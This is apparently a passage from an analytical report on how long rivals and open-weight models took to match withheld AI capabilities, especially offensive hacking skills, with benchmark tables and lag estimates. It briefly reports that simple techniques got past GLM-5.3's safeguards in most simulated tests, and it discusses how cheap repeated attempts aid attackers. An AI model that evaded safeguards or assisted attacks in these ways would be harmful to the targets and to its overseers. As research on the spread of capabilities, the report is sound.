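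A rival match for the stronger version of Mythos Preview is harder to date. In a July assessment, updated on 12 August, AISI and its American counterpart noted that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The most capable models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, as often as the stronger Mythos Preview or slightly more. If one of those was a public model from another company, the first rival match on this test came within 127 days. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been on sale since 9 June, so the best results may have come from Anthropic's models.

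Anthropic also withholds some capabilities from users of Fable 5, which followed Mythos Preview by 63 days, by diverting certain hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5, the unrestricted model underlying Fable 5, finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Diverted requests therefore go to a model that succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5 on this test.

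### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview was a major advance in both finding flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both abilities, but the evidence for the two is very different.

The evidence on finding flaws is ambiguous. Epoch found that 21 large organisations together recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also promised partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much searching had been funded.

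The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This saves a lot of work, since people have to check each reported flaw.

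The matching time for Mythos Preview therefore depends on which ability counts as the one Anthropic withheld. For finding flaws in a program the model is told to examine, it may be close to zero or even negative, as it was for voice cloning. The longer times below are for turning flaws into working attacks and chaining those attacks together.

### The lag of open models

In April, some forecasters expected such capabilities to spread in six months, and others in six to 18 months. In May, Amodei estimated that Chinese models would have them in six to 12 months.

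In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how many months open models lag behind the leading closed ones. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

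The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its own tests, rating GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

Another AISI measurement helps to show what such a lag means in practice. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace holds, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

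2^(L ÷ 4.7)

If the best open model is four months behind the frontier, frontier models would handle tasks 1.8 times as long as it can, measured by the time an expert needs. If it is seven months behind, they would handle tasks 2.8 times as long. When frontier models can handle a task that takes an expert ten hours, the best open model would handle one that takes roughly four to six hours.

If open models lag by four to seven months, counting from 7 April, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it had measured the lag against models released before those jumps. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would reach its level between March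 and June 2027.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first large open model released after AISI's measurement. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The two government institutes tested the model before that release, and published their results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 also trailed GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview, which had both averaged about 22 in April.

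K3 did worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. It gives the model a description of each flaw and scores how far the model gets towards full control of the target. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but did not gain full control with any of the flaws. The most capable models gained it with 20 of them on average.

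A second tester, Irregular, agreed. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, but reported no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems. K3 therefore did not match Mythos Preview.

A low success rate matters less to attackers who can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries. Open models also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was also a weaker attacker. Against a real company, though, each failed break-in would give defenders a chance to notice the attacker.

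### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, about 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The model has 320 billion weights, around a ninth as many as Kimi K3, which lets far more organisations run it.

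Anthropic treated GLM-5.3 as the open model that matched the withheld capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (29 September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

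This is a notable concession from the developer of the withheld model, but Anthropic also had an interest in making it. The company sells access to guarded models, and a warning about a free, poorly guarded competitor supports its case for guarding them. Fasano and colleagues also described a threshold that both models had crossed, and two models can cross the same threshold without performing equally well.

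Independent evidence suggests that open models had not matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the end of August 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. That corresponds to late January to late February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, its lag would have been less than five months.

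Irregular's tests gave similar results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models. If each attack got the same number of attempts, at most 23% of individual runs succeeded. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, so GLM-5.3 was behind it if the two sets of attacks were equally hard.

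Barry's figure is higher than the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July. The two groups' different tests may explain this, but a large jump at the frontier would also produce the increase. Until an open model gets past the jump, the best closed model it can match is one from before April. That model gets older every month, so the lag grows even while open models improve, then falls suddenly when one of them reaches the new level.

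Z.ai's launch post for GLM-5.3, as quoted by KrASIA, described "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities" rather than presenting it mainly as a hacking model. AISI had likewise concluded in April that such abilities were a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a rival can match a withheld hacking model while trying to build a better coding model, as most AI developers are.

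Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the other candidate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 211 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. These are the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws:

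| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks (7, 17, 18 and 19 solved). If the test was that small, removing the training material lowered the model's score by two tasks, and only one task separated it from DeepSeek's. The improvement over K3 is too large to be due to chance. In about three months, extra training on the same underlying model more than doubled its score.

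Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking. Those models had improved since April, so K3.1 Pro could trail them and still match Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a test comparing K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's test results cannot be compared with AISI's or Epoch's. An open model may have caught up with Mythos Preview by December 2026, but there is no good evidence that one did.

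These are the resulting times, counted from 7 April 2026:

| What counts as a match | First system to qualify | Matching time |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the early Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, hosted | GPT-5.5 | At most 23 days |
| Completes The Last Ones as often as the partners' version, hosted | Possibly a rival's model by 12 August | 127 days or less, if a rival built it |
| Builds complete exploits without help, weights public | GLM-5.3 | About 143 days |
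| Equals the partners' version overall, weights public | None shown by 5 December | More than 242 days |

Open developers passed the third test sooner than even the shortest April forecast predicted. For the fourth, the six-month forecast was too short, but the range of six to 18 months could still prove right. The fourth test is the better measure of Anthropic's technical lead, while the third better measures when ordinary attackers first had dangerous help that no company could cut off, and therefore how long defenders had to prepare.

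### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said they had told the US government first. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

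Outsiders have confirmed part of this. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

As far as the public could observe, two developers made this kind of discovery at nearly the same time, so neither had much of a lead. The real gap is unknown because they have not said when they made their discoveries. They have also not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, each is withholding something that the other has not matched.

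No one else has matched the capability, and the lower bound on their matching time was zero on the day of the disclosure. A third developer, Google DeepMind, may be close. In early November it had announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older, 1024-bit form of RSA within weeks. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

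The date when others match this result will be harder to observe than for any withheld model. A company that builds a rival to Mythos Preview usually wants customers to know about it, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency that finds a way to break encryption has strong reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders will find out when someone publishes a comparable result, which may be long after the first one was found.

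## Typical matching times and what explains the differences

Rivals took a median of about seven months to offer the public something comparable to a withheld capability, and it took a median of about eleven months for somebody to publish the weights of a comparable system. Individual cases varied widely. ElevenLabs opened voice cloning to everyone 18 days after Microsoft announced VALL-E, whereas no rival equalled AlphaFold 3 across its main tasks for two years. Most of the fast matches happened because a rival was already building something similar. Computing costs explain who can match a capability better than they explain how soon the first rival does.

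### The cases side by side

These times are in months and ordered by start date. Figures with a decimal come from exact dates, and whole numbers come from dates known only to the month.

| Withheld capability | Start | First rival match | Months | Open match | Months | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Feb 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | 6.2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6.2 | High |
| Meena | Jan 2020 | BlenderBot | 3 | BlenderBot | 3 | Medium |
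| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 15 | BLOOM | 26 | Medium |
| AlphaFold 2 | Nov 2020 | RoseTTAFold | 6.5 | None before DeepMind's own release | Over 7.4 | Medium |
| DALL-E | Jan 2021 | Midjourney | 18 | Stable Diffusion | 19.5 | Low |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | Character.AI or ChatGPT | 16–18 | Not dated | – | Low |
| First Claude | 2022, unannounced | ChatGPT | 3–9 | Not dated | – | Low |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | Midjourney | 3 | Stable Diffusion | 4.5 | Medium |
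| Imagen | May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF | 11.2 | DeepFloyd IF | 11.2 | Low |
| Make-A-Video and Imagen Video | Sept–Oct 2022 | ModelScope or Gen-2 | 6–9 | Uncertain | – | Low |
| VALL-E | Jan 2023 | ElevenLabs | 0.6 | VibeVoice at the latest | Up to 31.6 | Low |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | ElevenLabs | −4.7 | VibeVoice at the latest | Up to 26.3 | Low |
| Sora | Feb 2024 | Kling 1.5 | 7 | HunyuanVideo | 9.6 | Low |
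| Voice Engine | Mar 2024 | ElevenLabs | −14.2 | VibeVoice at the latest | Up to 16.9 | Medium |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | ESMFold2 | 24.6 | ESMFold2 | 24.6 | Medium |
| GPT-4o's image output | May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.0 | Qwen-Image | 15 | Medium |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | ElevenLabs | −16 | Not dated | – | Low |
| Reasoning text of o1 | Sept 2024 | R1-Lite preview | 2.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | Medium |
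| Movie Gen, silent video | Oct 2024 | Kling 1.5 | 0 | HunyuanVideo | 2.0 | Low |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4.3 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4.3 | Medium |
| IsoDDE, all abilities | Feb 2026 | None | Over 9.7 | None | Over 9.7 | Medium |
| Mythos Preview, looser test | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | GLM-5.3 | 4.7 | Medium |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | Apr 2026 | Probably GPT-5.6 Sol | Under 5 | None shown | Over 7.9 | Low |
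| Weights of Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Does not apply | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up to 4.9 | Medium |
| Weights of Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Does not apply | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | Medium |

Mythos Preview has two rows because its matching time depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, which tests the writing of attacks, so that skill was still unmatched in April.

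That wait probably ended by August. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models in July, which the testers did not name. In Z.ai's own figures, reproduced in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws, and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, within three points of CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Because the two ExploitBench scores come from different testers, they don't prove that an open model has matched Mythos Preview, but they suggest that a match is closer than the last column indicates.

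The medians cover only capabilities that a developer announced, so they exclude the first Claude. They also exclude the weights of the two Fable models, because every company that sells hosted access withholds its weights, and counting these two would mean counting dozens of others. For Mythos Preview, they use the partners' version. The first-match column also excludes Voicebox, Voice Engine, VALL-E 2 and Movie Gen, because a comparable rival was already public when their developers announced them.

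| | First rival match | Open match |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities counted | 17 | 15 |
| No match observed | 1 | 3 |
| Shortest time | 0.6 months | 2.0 months |
| Median | 7 months | 11.2 months |
| Longest time to a match | 24.6 months | 26 months |

Including the four excluded cases lowers the first median only to about six months, but it extends the range down to −16 months. The two columns cover different sets of capabilities, so the difference between their medians is not the typical time between the first rival match and the open match. In the 12 cases with both dates, the open match came a median of 1.5 months after the first rival match, and in five of those cases the same release was both. The longest interval was 11 months, for GPT-3.

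### Counting the capabilities that nobody has matched

Averaging only the completed cases understates the typical matching time, because slower cases are more likely to have no end date yet. Suppose rivals will match five capabilities after 2, 4, 6, 12 and 24 months. A count at eight months would include only the first three, which average 4 months, while the average for all five is 9.6 months.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it by estimating the share of survivors at each point in time. The equivalent here is the share of capabilities still unmatched after t months:

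S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each time up to t at which a match occurred has one factor. In that factor, d is the number of capabilities matched at that time, and n is the number still unmatched and under observation just before it. An unmatched capability counts in n until a match could no longer have been observed, and its removal does not count as a match.

The open matches show how this works. Six of the 15 capabilities had a match within 6.2 months, so 60% remained. AlphaFold 2 then dropped out at 7.4 months, when DeepMind published its own weights, and Mythos Preview at 7.9, because the count stops on 5 December 2026. Seven were left when HunyuanVideo matched Sora at 9.6 months, so the share fell to 60% × 6/7, or 51%. Here is the full estimate beside the one that ignores unmatched cases:

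| Months after the start | Still unmatched, all 15 | Still unmatched, only the 12 with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 83% |
| 6 | 67% | 58% |
| 9 | 60% | 50% |
| 12 | 41% | 33% |
| 18 | 31% | 25% |
| 24 | 21% | 17% |

Dropping the three unmatched cases would reduce the median from 11.2 months to 7.9. It would hardly change the first-match median, because only IsoDDE lacks a match by that measure.

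With only fifteen cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median time to an open match runs from about 4.5 to 19.5 months. The median also depends on how individual cases are judged. It falls to 9.6 months if GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview or if CogView counts as a match for DALL-E after five months, and to 6.2 months if both count.

The method also assumes that capabilities that drop out would have been as likely to be matched as those that remain. This is doubtful for AlphaFold 2, because RoseTTAFold was close behind when DeepMind published. IsoDDE may instead take longer to match than the method assumes if its private data turns out to be hard to replace. The open-match estimate leaves out the voice models because VibeVoice gives only the latest possible date for a match, and an earlier open model may have been good enough.

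### Famous cases and missing ones

The table contains the capabilities that people argued about, and fame probably shortens matching times because rivals can see from it what customers and journalists admire. In his study of GPT-3's spread for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked publicity about the model's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up similar projects, ahead of free computing and open software. Google also withheld its image generator Muse, but few people outside the field have heard of it, and nobody seems to have tried to work out when a rival matched it. If obscure systems take longer to match, the true medians are longer than those above.

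Capabilities that no developer announced are missing from the data, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. A company might keep quiet about its largest leads, which would take rivals longest to close, or about research it considers unremarkable. OpenAI's IM1 became public only by accident, and nobody can estimate how many others there are.

The 25 cases are also not fully independent, because some were matched by the same company or model. ElevenLabs was the first match in four cases, Stable Diffusion was the open match in two, and HunyuanVideo was the open match in another two. If Stability AI had failed to raise the money for Stable Diffusion, the open-match times in those two cases would have been longer.

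### How far open models lag in general

Several groups publish running estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Most of these estimates are between two and six months, well below the eleven-month median for withheld capabilities.

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first sale of a closed model with the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

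The index behind these scores, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, relies on item response theory. This method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, so two models can share a scale without having taken all the same tests. CAISI uses it as well, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

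Epoch AI averaged the gap over days instead of releases. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. Their test was lenient, because the open model had to score higher in only 5% of randomly resampled sets of benchmark scores. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average gap was six months.

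Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months from different data, the lengths of task that models can complete half the time, as measured by the non-profit METR. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their limit doubled every 5.5 months. The lag follows from those two numbers:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

This is a calendar lag. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving, is shorter here because open models were doubling their limit every 3.9 months. On Mozilla's figures, it is 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months.

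The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag as much as the method of calculating it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was level on a public index with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The month before, CAISI (2026) had put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimates may be longer partly because it includes private tests, which developers can't tune their models for. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private set, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Epoch AI also thinks that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones.

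The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry puts the lag for hacking at six to seven months.

Estimates of the trend also differ. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that the time open developers took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Both findings can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues time the response to one breakthrough per era, whereas Epoch AI averages over a whole period, including the weeks after each new closed release. The halving also depends on which models and benchmarks Cloutier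 and colleagues chose to represent each era, a choice they admit is subjective.

None of these lags can substitute for the time rivals took to match a withheld capability. Raschka's comparison excludes private models, so it omits Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists the omission of private models as one reason its own figure may be too low.

An index also averages many skills, while a developer usually withholds one, so a rival can be close behind on the index but far behind in the withheld skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, yet it scored less than half as high as the best American models at writing exploits. Moonshot then deliberately reduced that skill in K3.1 Pro, but Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, still places the model near the frontier in general ability.

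Finally, a lag measured back from an open model's release covers only levels that open models have reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index and the best open model scored 337. No average yet includes the time open developers will need to reach 368, so averaging these lags repeats the mistake of leaving out unmatched cases.

### Routes to a match

Training a large model from nothing takes more than a few weeks, so a rival that matches one very quickly had nearly always started before the announcement. The first rivals to VALL-E, DALL-E 2 and Mythos Preview had all started early in this way, and all arrived within about three months. By contrast, the public waited 15 months for a rival to GPT-3. Cottier doubts that other developers were independently arriving at the same result, and estimates that without OpenAI's papers it would have taken another six months for anyone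 to discover a model of that ability (with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months).

Rivals who copy a capability from a paper take longer than those already working on it, because they start only after the paper is published. Brown University students took six months to copy GPT-2, and Meta took 23 months to copy GPT-3. DeepFloyd IF, which was based on Google's Imagen paper, came out 11 months after it.

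More often, rivals make a fairly small change to an existing method, which Cottier calls incremental research. The developers of all nine GPT-3-like models that came before Meta's copy did this. Software tools, datasets and smaller models that other people publish make the next attempt easier, a process Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". The Brown students' use of Grover's code is a small example.

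Rivals took a median of about nine months to first match the ten capabilities in the table whose developers described the method, and 6.5 months for the seven whose developers gave no full account. This does not show that secrecy helps rivals, because most of the ten date from 2022 or earlier, when developers published more and few companies could compete, while most of the seven are recent. But it does suggest that the lack of a paper slows rivals less than one might expect once several well-funded groups are pursuing the same goal.

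Distillation requires a model's outputs to train on, so a rival could not have distilled Imagen or LaMDA, from which outsiders had only a few published samples. This may be one reason open developers keep up better with models on general sale than with withheld ones. Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the ways followers close the gap. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because nearly all the models used to measure the general lag are language models, the part of the field with the most competitors, while the withheld capabilities include some involving proteins and video. No match in the table is known to have depended on distillation.

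Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, might also explain why a rival can be strong in general but weak at the withheld skill. The rival would learn little from requests that the other model refuses or diverts. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting flaws, an explanation that is plausible but unproven.

Staff moves explain one case, Character.AI, which LaMDA's own builders opened to the public less than a year after founding the company.

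Leaks have mattered least. Stability AI was about to publish the leaked weights of Stable Diffusion anyway, and the rumours about Claude gave OpenAI news of the model but not the technology behind it. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models. The public record is less reliable on leaks and theft than on any other route, because a competent thief would leave little evidence.

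### What holds rivals back

Cottier concluded that access to computing was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and that expertise came next. These are his estimates for the original and for Meta's copy two years later:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
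| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures for GPT-3 are rough, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million for the cost of the final training run. He estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project of this kind. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost around $660,000, so data was not a serious barrier.

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years. Cottier attributes this partly to better chips, since those Meta used could be up to six times as efficient, and he thinks published methods and software had made the work technically easier as well. A rival with less money than the original developer can therefore simply wait. If the price keeps falling at that rate, a rival whose budget is B has to wait for a model that originally cost C for about

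24 × log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(7) months

A rival with half the original budget would wait between eight and nine months, and one with a tenth of it would wait about 28 months. These figures are extrapolated from one pair of models, but they show how the price of computing can delay rivals even when nobody is keeping a secret.

For the open match, the cost explanation fits GPT-2 and GPT-3 fairly well. OpenGPT-2, at about $50,000 a training run, took six months to appear, and BLOOM, the open match for GPT-3, took 26. Stable Diffusion fits less well, because it cost up to twelve times as much as a run of OpenGPT-2 and still arrived sooner. Its developers did have a head start, however.

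Cost is much worse at explaining when the first rival match appeared. Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, yet OpenAI had a partial match on sale in 16 days because it already owned the computers. Cost also doesn't explain the delay in matching AlphaFold 3. University researchers and start-ups trained similar models within months, but those models lacked its accuracy on antibodies for another year or more. More computing might have helped, but the developers probably needed a better method. Rivals to IsoDDE may be held back by a lack of private data, which was hardly an obstacle to matching GPT-3.

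Expertise and money can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a group with about $2 million for computing could have copied GPT-3 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. A group with $10 million would have had more room for mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years' experience training large models. Smaller models were easier to copy. Two newcomers to the field copied GPT-2, though Connor Leahy's attempt failed.

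Rivals now match language models faster, probably because more companies have both the money and the people to do so than in 2020. The median time to a first rival match was between 10 and 11 months for GPT-2, Meena, GPT-3 and LaMDA, and just over four months for o1's reasoning text, the olympiad model and Mythos Preview. Seven cases are weak evidence of a trend, and there is no sign of one outside language models. AlphaFold 3 took longer to match than AlphaFold 2, and IsoDDE has already gone unmatched for longer than AlphaFold 2 did.

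Matching times also depend on whether a rival is willing to release what it has built, not just on whether it can afford to build it. Several groups kept their copies of GPT-2 private, and DeepMind kept quiet about Gopher for a year, so the matching times in both cases reflect those decisions as well as the developers' ability.

Developers' willingness to release matters most for the open match, because few of the groups that can afford to build a leading model publish its weights. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro suggest some hesitation among the main Chinese developers about releasing models that can hack. If these companies become more cautious, open matches for dangerous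 capabilities will take longer, even if the companies develop the models just as quickly.

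## Whether withholding changed the pace of competition

Rivals took a median of about seven months to match a withheld capability, but withholding did not necessarily delay them by that long. Some would have taken just as long if the developer had released everything at once, and others began only because the developer refused to share. In the best-studied case, GPT-3, OpenAI probably sped up the strongest rivals more by publishing a paper about the model than it slowed anyone down by keeping the code and data private. It is easier to check how defenders used the time, at least for Claude Mythos Preview. Seven months after the announcement, maintainers of open-source software had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

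### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of withholding on a rival is the difference between two dates:

effect = date the rival caught up − date it would have caught up after an immediate full release

Nobody can observe the second date, and the matching time does not include it. The matching time measures how long the public waited for a substitute, since an immediate release would have cut that wait to zero, but it is not by itself evidence that the rival worked more slowly.

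With GPT-2, the two measures probably give opposite results. Withholding kept such a model from the public for 189 days, until OpenGPT-2 was released. But it also gave at least two more groups a reason to learn how to build one. OpenGPT-2's makers and the Grover team built their own models when they couldn't get OpenAI's, and they would probably have used the original if OpenAI had published it at once. Similarly, Meta and BigScience both gave the lack of access to models like GPT-3 as a reason for building theirs.

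A very short matching time usually means that withholding had no effect on when the rival caught up. GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. A long matching time doesn't prove that withholding delayed the rival. BLOOM came out 26 months after GPT-3, but the price of computing would have slowed anyone training such a model, regardless of what OpenAI published.

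Announcements complicate the comparison further, because rivals learn from them that a capability is possible and worth paying for. A developer that announces a model but withholds it both encourages and hinders rivals, and the net effect may be to speed them up or slow them down. Separating the two effects requires comparing the announcement with silence and the withholding with a full release.

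### What GPT-3's paper gave away

Cottier estimated both effects in his case studies for Rethink Priorities. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

He first estimated when people would have expected a model as large as GPT-3, partly by extending past trends in the computing used to train AI models. Depending on the trend, the answers ranged from 9 to 75 months after GPT-3's actual publication. Overall, he concluded that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early (5 to 17 months), and he took this as a first guess at how much it had sped up rivals.

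He then used his judgement to lower the guess to six months, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and partly because the leading developers had been taking more interest in such models since about 2018. He also widened the range because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

The direction of the effect is fairly credible. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", and another researcher guessed that it had moved other laboratories' work forward by about a year. The size is much less certain. Six months is one careful person's judgement, based on a handful of conversations and some noisy trend lines, and Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from that of inside knowledge or of the excitement that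 followed. (His estimate that rivals would have needed another six months to discover such a model without OpenAI's papers is the same number reused, so it is not a second piece of evidence.)

Cottier also estimated how much rivals gained or lost from particular decisions about what to publish:

| Cause | Rival | Effect on the rival's model | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published the paper | Google and DeepMind | 6 months sooner | 1–18 months |
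| OpenAI published its training settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks sooner | 0–6 weeks |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | EleutherAI | 2 months later | 1–6 months |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | Meta | 2 weeks later | 1–6 weeks |
| No large enough public dataset, or code to prepare one | EleutherAI | 4 weeks later | 1–10 weeks |

These are also informed guesses. For example, he based EleutherAI's two months on its volunteers having worked on their own code for more than a year, and Meta's two weeks on a project log that covers about 11 weeks. The intervals for the paper and for the code overlap, so secrecy may have slowed EleutherAI by as much as publicity sped up Google.

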